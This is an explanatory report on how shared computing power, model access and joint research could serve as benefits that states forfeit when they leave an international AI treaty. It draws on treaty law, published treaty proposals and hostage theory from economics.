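# Shared compute and joint research access as benefits forfeited on leaving an AI treaty

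## What members of an AI treaty would share, and the ways a state can leave

A treaty on advanced AI would bind member states to rules on building and using the most capable systems. It could also give them benefits that outsiders do not get, such as computing power, access to leading models, safety research and places in joint laboratories. If a state loses these benefits when it leaves, they act as a hostage, meaning something a party values and will forfeit if it breaks or quits an agreement.

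Suppose a mid-sized country with no large data centres of its own trains its models on a cluster that it owns jointly with a dozen other states. Its government gives the required six months' notice that it is leaving the treaty. Its engineers can use the cluster as before until the notice expires, when the operator closes their accounts and any unfinished training run stops. The country keeps every model it finished and downloaded, and its engineers still know how to manage a run across thousands of chips, but they no longer have anywhere to do it.

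Much of what this would require already exists in Europe. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. It pooled the resources of 35 countries when Britain joined, according to the UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024). Under the European Union's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC, the Union's share of time on the largest machines matches its share of the cost, up to half, and the rest goes to the states that host or co-fund the machine. When the Netherlands joined the consortium behind the LUMI supercomputer, Dutch researchers got a national share of its time. Any member may leave EuroHPC, and its exit becomes final six months after it gives notice. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) extended the scheme to "AI gigafactories", facilities large enough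 to develop and run very large models. It also provided for agreements with individual non-EU countries on who may take part and who may use the machines. EuroHPC is not an AI treaty, though, because its members do not accept limits on their AI work in return for computing time.

The imagined case raises two questions. The first is whether the prospect of losing the cluster would have kept the country in the treaty, which depends on whether it would lose at least as much as it would gain by leaving. The second is whether the other members could actually impose that loss. The answers can differ. A country with plenty of data centres might lose the shared cluster completely and hardly notice. Another might care a great deal about a model but have already copied it, so the other members could no longer take it away.

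### Service, copy and experience

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort what states could share by its place in the production of AI: inputs (computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods), then access to finished systems, then money. They point out that states could tie access to compliance with safety rules, but also that powerful states could use it to coerce weaker ones. For a cut-off, the withdrawal of benefits from a state that has left or that the others have removed, the form of a benefit matters more than its place in production. The other members can stop supplying a service, but the state keeps any copies it holds, and experience goes with the people who have it.

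Members of a treaty can share compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, as a service that they pay for jointly and use under common rules. Dennis and colleagues note that cloud access can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed". Pooled compute is the easiest benefit to switch off, but the other members can't withdraw a model that a departing state has already trained on the cluster and taken home. Cutting off access also depends on where the hardware is. EuroHPC's supercomputers must be in participating states that belong to the EU, so countries like Norway and Switzerland can use them but not host them. If the departing state is the host, it keeps the building, and the other members need its cooperation to log in. Chips that members have shipped to a state as a gift or purchase raise the same difficulty.

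A treaty can give members a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, either as a hosted service or as a copy. Under hosted access, members use the model over a network while the provider keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the provider can end the benefit by closing a member's account. If the treaty instead gives members the weights, each can run the model for as long as it has enough chips, and nobody can switch it off from outside. A state that leaves with the weights still loses access to newer models, and its copy becomes outdated. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which gives some idea of how short a lead at the frontier is.

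Shared safety research consists mostly of papers, test methods, software and accounts of what went wrong in training runs, which cannot be recalled once a member's researchers have read them. Cutting off a state that leaves the treaty would therefore stop only the flow of new results. The remaining members might not want to do even that, since an accident in a state outside the treaty could hurt them too. Dennis and colleagues cite the precedent of the United States sharing its satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision is bad for everybody.

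Places in a joint laboratory are harder to classify. The desk, the equipment and the seat on the committee that sets the research programme are services, which end with membership. Switzerland has already felt this kind of pressure over AI. Swissinfo reported that its role in a planned European AI initiative would depend heavily on repairing its relations with the EU. Visiting scientists keep what they have learned when their state leaves the treaty, but the best of them might prefer to stay with the laboratory rather than return home. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, and a well-funded international laboratory would presumably also draw researchers away from their home countries.

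The value of each benefit also depends on the others. Dennis and colleagues observe that a large amount of one resource is worth little without the rest, for example chips without engineers who can use them. Losing access to one shared resource can therefore make the resources a state keeps less useful. The country in the opening case may hold the weights of an excellent model, but without the cluster it may be unable to run the model for more than a few users. This indirect damage would be small for the United States or China, which have their own data centres.

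### Four ways a membership ends

A state can withdraw from a treaty without the other members' agreement by giving notice and waiting out the notice period. *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (Opinio Juris, 2005) quotes Laurence Helfer, a scholar of treaty exit, who describes exit clauses as "a lawful, public mechanism for a state to terminate its treaty obligations". Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) explains that withdrawal differs from termination, which ends the treaty for every party. Cutting off a departing state's access to shared compute depends on the treaty continuing without it, because the remaining members have to run the cluster and refuse the state's logins.

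States rarely leave international organisations. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* counts 488 exits across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) finds that withdrawals often have negative consequences and are often temporary, and that many are attempts to change the institution. This complicates the hostage idea a little, because a government that expects to return within a few years, on better terms, will count only a few years of lost benefits.

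A suspended state remains a member, but some or all of its duties and benefits stop. The other members can suspend a state, or a state can suspend its own participation. Russia did the latter with New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, alleging American violations. Finke records that the treaty has since expired. A member of an AI treaty could likewise stop observing the limits without ever giving notice of withdrawal, and insist that it is still owed its computing time.

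Expulsion is removal by the other members. EuroHPC's governing board can expel a country that does not meet its obligations, but this requires the Union's vote and at least half the votes of the participating states. According to Good Authority, organisations and governments use "expulsion" and "suspension" interchangeably, and only a handful of expulsions have ever been permanent. A threat to expel a state permanently would therefore have very little precedent.

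The last way is expiry, where an arrangement runs out and the parties do not renew it. Switzerland had been associated with the EU's research programmes since 2004, a status that lets a non-EU country pay in and participate on nearly the same terms as members. In 2021 its government broke off talks on a much broader agreement with the EU. Swissinfo's *Why is Horizon Europe important for Switzerland and the European Union?* reports that a month later the European Commission announced it would treat Switzerland as a non-associated country in Horizon Europe, the new programme. Switzerland lost its associated status without withdrawing, because the old programme had ended and the status was not renewed for the new one.

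Strictly speaking, only withdrawal counts as exit, and it is the most direct test of whether a threatened loss deters states from leaving. The Swiss government lost the research programme because it turned down a different agreement, so its case is mostly evidence about how much a cut-off hurts and whether the other side will carry it out. Russia's isolation after 2022 calls for the same caution, since other governments and institutions imposed much of it. A dataset of exits also omits the cases where the threat worked, because those states stayed.

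### The default law of withdrawal

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties operate, sets out how a state may leave an AI treaty. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 gives a state no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

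A state that leaves anyway commits a material breach under Article 60. The other parties may then suspend or end the treaty in their relations with it, but only unanimously, so a single friendly government could block the cut-off. A party specially affected by the breach may act on its own to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. The drafters can replace these rules with a voting rule, as EuroHPC's did.

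Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. This favours the members who stay, because a departing state cannot drop the limits on training and keep using the shared cluster. Article 70 is more useful to the departing state. Withdrawal ends its future duties but does not affect rights or legal situations that arose while the treaty was being carried out. On a plain reading, a government that lawfully received model weights has no default duty to delete them, so drafters who want that duty must write it into the treaty. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any point before it takes effect, which makes giving notice a fairly low-risk way to open a negotiation.

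Security treaties usually have an exit clause, and a common form lets a state leave to protect its "supreme interests". The model is Article X of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are, but it alone decides whether they justify leaving. The United States used a clause with the same wording to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993, withdrew the notice before the period ran out, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many other parties still do not recognise that withdrawal, but North Korea has not returned. Under a clause like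 this, a state can leave legally by sending a letter and waiting a few months, so whatever keeps it in the treaty has to be something other than the exit rules.

The NPT also combines restraint with access to technology, as an AI treaty with shared benefits would. Article IV gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

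Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an agreement that caps the computing power used in AI training. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, because members should have time to stay ahead of an outsider that has started to build. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements whose notice periods other researchers had compared. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

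The same construction times weaken the threat of losing shared compute, because a departing state may be able to build a replacement during its notice period. Until the notice takes effect, the state is still a member and the others still owe it access. At the fastest speeds Finke cites, the twelve months in Article 56 are enough to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, provided the state can get the chips. Meanwhile, it can finish its training runs on the shared cluster and download whatever the rules allow. Three months would leave much less time for this, but would also give the remaining members less warning. Drafters could end some benefits when the notice arrives instead of when it expires, but the treaty would need to say so, because under Article 70 the parties' duties to each other end only when the withdrawal takes effect.

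## What published AI treaty proposals give members and take from those who leave

Several research groups have proposed terms for an AI treaty, and three of the six main proposals include draft treaty text. Four of the six would have states build advanced AI together and share the results, while the other two would have states stop building it. A joint project can stop providing services to a state that leaves, but a treaty to halt development offers few services to withdraw, so it has to take something else from that state.

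Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a joint project, an "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Intelsat was an international consortium for communications satellites, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European institute costing €30–35 billion over its first three years, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) write *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent but too little computing power to reach the frontier alone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes both an American-led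 project among allies and a separate agreement on who may import advanced chips.

Both halt treaties come from authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same text but puts the United States and China in charge.

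| Proposal | What members get | What non-members get | What happens on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Profits, votes, the right to buy frontier chips | In good standing: paid model access, some profits, AI trade. Otherwise no AI trade | No withdrawal clause |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Full members: votes and the most sensitive models. Partial members: lower-security work | Firms and universities may join selected programmes | Rules for suspension and expulsion, none for voluntary exit |
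| Abecassis and colleagues | Guaranteed cheap access to joint models, licences, research findings | Possible status as research partners | No terms |
| Belfield | Advanced chips for compliant states; tiered access to the joint project | No advanced chips | Chip imports stop |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The right to own and run large chip clusters under inspection | Almost no chips or chipmaking tools | 12 months' notice; the state gives up or disables its large clusters |
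| Scher and colleagues | The same | The same | The same, under American and Chinese oversight |

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), list options for sharing benefits but do not propose a treaty. They sort benefits into inputs, access and money. Members under Forethought's proposal would receive all three. Members of the MIRI treaties would receive almost nothing but inputs, mostly in the form of permission to keep what they already own.

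### Designs that withhold a future service

In Forethought's plan, the founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the other founders hold 15% between them. Later members, including companies, can buy another 23% in stages. The last 10% goes to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population.

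Members receive profits in proportion to their investment and may buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better). In return, they agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) unless the organisation approves. A non-member is in good standing if it verifiably keeps to the same limit and has not attacked members. It can then buy access to the models the project has opened up and trade in AI products, and members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing loses all AI-related trade.

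The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so what a state loses by leaving has to be inferred from these categories. Suppose Canada left but kept to the training limit. It would become a non-member in good standing, losing its vote and its right to buy frontier chips, but it could keep using the models. If it then started an enormous training run, it would lose nearly everything. The treaty therefore penalises breaking the limit much more heavily than leaving. This is arguably right, since a state that leaves quietly and trains nothing dangerous does little harm. But it also lets a government take the first step towards a breakout while giving up fairly little.

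The draft also leaves open whether a departing state keeps, sells or forfeits its shares. This is a serious gap because shares carry votes. Declaring a country not in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes, which the other members cannot reach while the United States holds 52%. If the United States left and kept its shares and their votes, it could conceivably block its own punishment.

Forethought proposes physical safeguards to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has produced AGI. Because half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, all the founders would have access to kill switches, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The draft treaty text includes neither safeguard, although it does give ownership of the models to the organisation rather than its members.

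The proposal has no withdrawal clause, so the default rules of the Vienna Convention would apply. Forethought gives no reason for the omission and presents the whole proposal as work in progress. The treaty is also interim, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Membership could therefore lapse when the interim treaty does, much as Switzerland's association lapsed when the old EU research programme ended.

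Petropoulos and colleagues pay more attention to expelling members. They think that existing international institutions often lack adequate rules for this, and they suggest penalties that escalate from suspended voting rights to restricted access to sensitive technology and finally expulsion. Members could be expelled for passing on technology without permission or for deliberate obstruction. The chapters on membership, funding and legal form contain no terms for voluntary withdrawal, though they note that CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding and are then free, in theory, to withdraw. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer the Joint Undertaking as a legal form. EuroHPC has the same form, so its six-month exit clause would be an obvious one to copy.

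A departing member would lose more as the institute's models became more dangerous. At first the institute would publish its models openly, so non-members would have the same models as members. Once the models were too risky to publish, it would license the weights to vetted firms. It would keep the weights to itself only for the most dangerous models, which it would run for customers. The institute could cut off a departing member completely only at this last stage, because firms with licensed weights would still have their copies. The threat of losing model access would therefore be weakest in the institute's early years.

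Losing access to the institute's computing power would be a more lasting penalty for leaving. About €25 billion of the initial budget would go into data centres, and Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a member that left would lose access to each replacement as well as the original machines. Replacing that access alone would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of hardware for a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to more than $20 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading training run from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion.

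Abecassis and colleagues set no exit terms, and harsh ones would fit poorly with their argument for the partnership. They warn mid-sized countries against relying on American or Chinese models because the provider can restrict, degrade or end the service. The partnership would instead give its members "guaranteed, cheap access" to models they had built together. A cut-off clause would make that access depend on the other partners' good opinion, and a government that joined to avoid being cut off by a provider might reasonably object.

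They also expect that a group of states with differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology across the board. They count this as an advantage because it would spread the technology more widely. But it is also a reason to doubt that members would carry out a threat to cut off a state that leaves. The founders would still have to decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or release them openly, so there might not be a service to withdraw.

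Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let only states that meet an international agency's standards for regulating frontier AI import the most advanced chips. Belfield models it on the nuclear non-proliferation regime but points out that the supply of chips is more concentrated. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A handful of governments could therefore run the scheme: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. For the joint AI project, Belfield's closest analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, where how much each of three tiers of partners paid determines how much technology they get and their place in the queue.

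A state that left the chip agreement would keep the chips it had but receive no more, so the penalty would take effect slowly. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the stock of useful chips outside a coalition to shrink gradually as hardware fails and becomes obsolete. If chips last four years, a departing state might notice little effect for the first couple of years. Belfield also describes chips that would slow down or stop without regular approval from another party, so a departing state could lose the use of chips already delivered.

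### Designs that require a state to surrender what it holds

Both MIRI treaties ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the MIRI limit, so the ban would cover models the public already uses. Members would have no new frontier models to share. Under Article XIII, a member has no access even to permitted models that others have trained, unless the owner agrees.

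Under Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. They must keep large clusters in declared facilities, open to inspection. Article VI lets members trade AI chips with each other with a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. The MIRI team also wants to offer members time on the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial uses, and technical help for poorer countries. No article obliges members to provide these benefits, so a state that left would lose no guaranteed computing time.

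Article XV lets a state leave on the same "supreme interests" grounds as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but requires 12 months' notice. During those months the state must help the treaty's officials certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved holders outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover practically every AI data centre in the country.

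This is much more than the loss of a service, as a rough calculation shows. Abecassis and colleagues cite an October 2025 count of AI chips that puts the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s and China at 231,000. At the price in the draft, the American chips would be worth about $34 billion and the Chinese ones about $7 billion. The true figures are presumably much higher, because the count is more than a year old and covers only known clusters. These estimates also leave out the chip factories and everything the chips would have earned.

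Article XV requires the surrender during the notice period, while the state is still a member. This makes legal sense because a state's treaty duties normally end when it withdraws. It also explains why the notice period is so long. MIRI's twelve months allow time to dismantle data centres and check the result, whereas Finke's four-month period is based on construction times. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for these measures in earlier withdrawal clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for comparison, requires 90 days' notice.

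It is much less clear why a departing state would hand over its chips. The remaining members can close its account on a shared cluster without its help, but they need its cooperation to collect chips from its territory. They would be asking this of a government that has just declared its supreme interests to be at stake. If the state is leaving to build more powerful AI, it needs those chips.

The most important consequences of leaving are military. Article XII of both drafts allows "protective actions" against any state, member or not, that is trying to build superintelligence. Other measures, such as sanctions, should normally come first, but the permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Article XV adds that a state which cooperates in its own disarmament helps everyone avoid such actions. Scher and colleagues, whose Article XV makes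 the consequences of leaving explicit, admit that leaving is hard to prevent. They give the example of North Korea, which quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons despite sanctions.

The paper also lists ways to move the chips out of a state's sole control before any state wants to leave. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, members could require chips to have licences that several governments must keep renewing, or they could put important data centres in third countries. Under any of these arrangements, leaving would be closer to losing a service than to handing over an asset. The published treaty text includes none of them, in order to keep deterrence to a minimum.

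The two MIRI drafts differ mainly in who would supervise an exit. In the website version, a new agency with a 15-member council would do it, and most council decisions need only a majority, so a departing state could not block them alone. Scher and colleagues replace this with an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. A smaller state's exit would therefore be supervised by two very powerful states. But if China gave notice, it would presumably keep its seat for the next 12 months. Since the Council must approve who receives a departing state's chips, China could veto every proposed recipient. The treaty would still require China to disable the chips, but the United States, the only other Council member, could not order an inspection without China's consent.

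Both versions also try to make leaving less attractive in advance. Before a member can receive chipmaking equipment, officials must assess the risk that it will withdraw. Scher and colleagues would also allow a cap on the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member can stockpile chips and then leave. These rules would probably be more effective than the surrender clause, because they apply while the state still has reasons to cooperate.

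### What governments have agreed so far

"CERN for AI" is the only one of these ideas with a prominent political sponsor. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, has called for such an institute, though not on the specific terms Petropoulos and colleagues suggest.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding a different kind of body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. No copy of the agreement was found, so it is unclear what members receive and how they can leave. If it has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention's default rules would be the starting point here too.

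Research for this report found no reliable account of where AI talks between the United States and China stood in late 2026. The proposals differ in how much they depend on such talks. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would invite China as a member but not a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that cannot start without both governments, but they judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. The existing agreement they cite is a narrow one from 2024 that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons.

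One proposal would reach a treaty in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and exchange some information. They would then pool resources and notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. This order could matter a good deal for exit, because states that had come to depend on the shared resources would already have something to lose by leaving when the limits took effect.

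## Hostage theory: when the threat of losing a benefit keeps a state in

A state that would lose benefits by leaving a treaty will still leave if it expects to gain more than it loses. Economists and sociologists have worked out how much a party must stand to lose before others can rely on it, mostly by studying house buyers, suppliers and employees. Much of this theory applies to an AI treaty, although a membership benefit is a weaker hostage than most of those they considered.

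### How a hostage makes a promise believable

The economist Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can gain power over others by limiting its own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. If the buyer first makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he won't pay more than $16,000, his claim becomes true, and the seller has to take the offer or lose the sale.

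A promise is hard to believe when the person making it will later gain by breaking it. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can promise to keep quiet, but once free he has good reason to talk. If he confesses to a crime of his own, the kidnapper can expose him if he talks, which makes the promise more credible. Companies can rely on courts to hold them to their promises, and Schelling counts the right to be sued among their privileges because without it nobody would lend to them. A state that promises to limit its AI training usually has no court that could enforce the promise, so it needs another way to make it credible.

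The sociologist Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, presents the problem as a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then honours or abuses that trust. For example, treaty members could be deciding whether to share advanced chips with a state that might use them to break the training limits. If they refuse, the state gets a payoff of 2. If they share, it gets 5 by complying and 8 by cheating. The members can see that the state would cheat, so they refuse, even though both sides would be better off if the members shared the chips and the state complied.

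Now suppose the state puts up a hostage worth 4 to it, which it forfeits if it cheats. It then gets 4 if it cheats and 5 if it complies, so the members can safely share the chips. In Raub's model, the hostage has to be worth more to its owner than the extra payoff from abusing trust, which here is 3. The state would offer such a hostage voluntarily, because it ends up with 5 instead of 2.

In this game, the state risks something it already owns. Other members supply most membership benefits, however, so a state that leaves loses only future deliveries. This makes joining easier, since a state that gives up nothing to enter is no worse off if the benefits later stop. Money or hardware that a state has contributed to a joint project is closer to a traditional hostage.

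### Binding, compensating and signalling

Raub distinguishes three ways a hostage can encourage trust. It can bind its owner by adding a loss to any breach. It can compensate the victim, if the victim receives what the owner forfeits. And it can signal that the owner is reliable, if an unreliable party would have expected to lose too much by offering it. An employee who agrees to repay his training costs if he quits early is bound, and the repayment would partly compensate his employer. An employee who buys a house near the office has also made quitting expensive, but the employer gets nothing from the house. The purchase does suggest that the employee doesn't expect to leave for a job in another city.

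A membership benefit can bind a state if the loss is large enough, but it gives the other members very little compensation. If a state leaves and trains a dangerous model, the others get back only its share of time on the cluster. Raub finds that compensation is particularly important where things can go wrong even though nobody cheats. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) paired a game-theoretic model with an empirical test, and Raub's survey of this and later experiments concludes that hostages which compensate the other party had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. The experiments used simple two-player games, so they don't show how large the effect would be between governments.

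Accepting a benefit also doesn't show that a state intends to stay. A government that secretly plans to leave in three years has as much reason to take free computing time as one that plans to stay, and perhaps more. Raub shows that a hostage separates reliable from unreliable parties only if posting it is less of a burden for the reliable ones. A treaty could get such a signal by asking new members for something that is a light burden for a state that means to stay but a heavy one for a state planning a breakout, such as paying several years' contributions in advance or moving some of its chips to a third country.

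### The stay condition

Raub's inequality covers one loss at one moment, but a state that leaves an AI treaty loses benefits every year until it can replace them. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of membership, net of dues. A cut-off removes only a fraction *r* of this benefit, the recoverable share, because the state keeps the models it has copied and what its scientists have learned. The state needs *T* years, the replacement time, to build or buy a substitute. Governments care less about later years, so a loss one year away counts *d* times as much as the same loss today, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

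The state loses *r* × *b* in the first year, *r* × *b* × *d* in the second, and so on for *T* years. Adding these up gives:

loss from leaving = *r* × *b* × (1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*^(*T*−1)) = *r* × *b* × (1 − *d*^*T*) / (1 − *d*)

The state's gain from leaving, *G*, includes everything it gets from escaping the treaty's limits, such as profits from a more powerful model or a military advantage. The state stays if its loss from leaving is at least as large as *G*.

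If a state gets $10 billion a year from membership and a cut-off would remove 60% of that, leaving would lose it $6 billion a year until it replaced the lost benefits. If replacing them takes four years and the state's discount factor is 0.9, the yearly losses are worth $6 billion, $5.4 billion, $4.9 billion and $4.4 billion today, or about $20.6 billion in total. The state stays if it would gain that much or less by leaving.

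| Case | Recoverable share *r* | Replacement time *T* | Largest gain the threat can outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 4 years | $20.6 billion |
| Half the recoverable share | 0.3 | 4 years | $10.3 billion |
| Half the replacement time | 0.6 | 2 years | $11.4 billion |
| Both halved | 0.3 | 2 years | $5.7 billion |
| Double the replacement time | 0.6 | 8 years | $34.2 billion |

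Halving *r* halves the loss. Halving *T* cuts it by slightly less than half, because it removes the later years, which count for less. Even if the state could never replace the benefits, it would lose only $60 billion, six times the yearly benefit. Doubling *b* doubles the loss, but it is probably the most expensive way for the other members to do so. They might get the same result by raising *r*, which they can do by hosting models that they would otherwise have handed over as copies.

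The Vienna Convention's default notice period of twelve months weakens the threat, because the state can use that year to build its substitute. If it does, it goes without the benefits for three years instead of four, and the largest gain from leaving that the threat can outweigh falls from $20.6 billion to $16.3 billion.

The formula overstates the loss in one respect, because a real substitute would arrive gradually. If the state replaced a quarter of what it had lost after each year, its loss would be about $13.6 billion. But the formula also understates the loss by leaving out the price of the substitute, and a state that has to buy its own data centre may well spend more than it saves in dues.

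The members of a treaty can also lengthen *T* without adding benefits. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, points out that a buyer who invests in equipment useful only for one supplier's product has made a commitment without posting a bond, since cancelling the order would waste the equipment. Similarly, a state whose engineers have written all their software for the shared cluster's chips would have to rewrite that software, as well as replace the hardware, if it left.

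### Why the holder should not want the hostage

A hostage that both sides value creates a new risk, because the party holding it may look for an excuse to keep it. Williamson made this point about contracts between firms in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and expanded it in the book. In his model, a supplier has to build specialised equipment for a buyer who might later cancel. A cash bond equal to the supplier's investment seems efficient, since cash is worth the same to both and the bond fully covers the supplier's loss, but a supplier who can keep the bond may prefer a cancellation to a sale. He can then engage in what Williamson calls contrived cancellation, withholding information that the buyer needs or doing only the minimum that the contract requires, and blaming the buyer when the deal collapses.

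His illustration is a king who must hand over one of two daughters, whom he loves equally. He should send the ugly one, on the theory that her captors will be less tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017), in an entry on the "ugly princess" in a reference work on law and economics, uses the same feature to distinguish a hostage, which matters to the giver but has little or no value to the taker, from collateral, which both sides generally value equally.

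A hostage that is worth more to the victim provides better compensation when forfeited, but it is also more tempting to seize. Williamson compares several arrangements, from full payment on cancellation to merging the two firms, but he offers no general solution and warns that all the feasible arrangements may be flawed.

Pooled compute is a fairly tempting hostage to seize, because chips are general-purpose and any member with an AI industry can use more of them. Suppose ten states each pay $2 billion for a shared cluster and get a tenth of its time. If the others expel one, its $2 billion worth of computing time becomes available to them. Split nine ways, this is worth about $220 million to each remaining member, which is probably too little for them to start a diplomatic quarrel over. If the state that hosts the cluster takes the whole share, it gains the full $2 billion. Williamson thinks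 the danger of seizure is greatest when the holder keeps the specialised equipment and could move into the buyer's business, and a host country with its own AI companies fits this description closely.

The host also knows more than the other members about what the data center contains. Williamson describes suppliers who spend less than the full investment they claim to have made, then use a technicality to keep the bond. States paying for a cluster abroad would need to verify how many chips it contains.

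Hosted access to a frontier model is a better hostage by this standard. A government whose ministries and companies rely on the model would suffer badly from losing it, while the provider would gain only a little spare capacity and lose a paying customer. The other members lose least by withdrawing time on a shared cluster, so they also have the most reason to withdraw it unfairly.

Drafters could give the other members less reason to expel a state for its share of the pooled compute. They could leave that state's compute time idle, but if chips last about four years, each idle year would waste a quarter of the hardware's life. Giving the time to poorer countries with no vote on the expulsion would waste less. Drafters could also have the time sold and the departing state refunded, but that would reduce the penalty for leaving. Williamson notes that the threat of terminating a franchise does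 little if the franchisee can sell it to the highest bidder. Likewise, the threat of losing shares in Forethought's project would do little if a departing state could sell them.

Another solution is reciprocal hostages, where each side holds something belonging to the other. Raub calls this an obvious remedy when both parties might cheat. Two states could each host part of the other's computing capacity, so that neither could seize the other's machines without risking its own. This works best when the two shares are about equal, but an AI treaty would include states of very different sizes.

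### Too large a hostage

In the simple version of Raub's model, a larger hostage is never a problem, because an honest party always gets it back. Raub finds this implausible and adds the possibility that an honest party may lose its hostage by bad luck, so it will refuse to post one that is too valuable. Inspectors under an AI treaty could make mistakes, for instance by misreading a large scientific computation as a forbidden training run. A state that had kept its own data centres would then lose only the extra benefits of membership, but one that had let them run down in favour of the shared cluster would be worse off than if it had never joined. So the dependence that makes *T* long and the threat strong could also put careful governments off joining.

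When a state would lose too much by leaving, other members are also tempted to make demands on it that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose the state in the earlier example, which would lose $20.6 billion by leaving, would gain only $12 billion. The other members could insist on concessions over trade or a United Nations vote, costing it up to $8.6 billion, before leaving became the better choice. This margin grows with the value of the benefits.

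Political scientists call this political hold-up, and have found evidence of it in trade. Membership of the World Trade Organization increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, because it limited their ability to hold up trading partners for foreign-policy concessions. It also increased investment in fixed capital and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, as one would expect if companies had previously held back for fear that a government would exploit their dependence. An institution can therefore make dependence safer, but only if its rules restrict what members may demand.

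Schelling describes one such restriction. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one of them may threaten to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. The threat fails if the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss anything but cheese and cars. An AI treaty could similarly list the only grounds on which members may cut off a state, and let an independent body decide whether those grounds apply.

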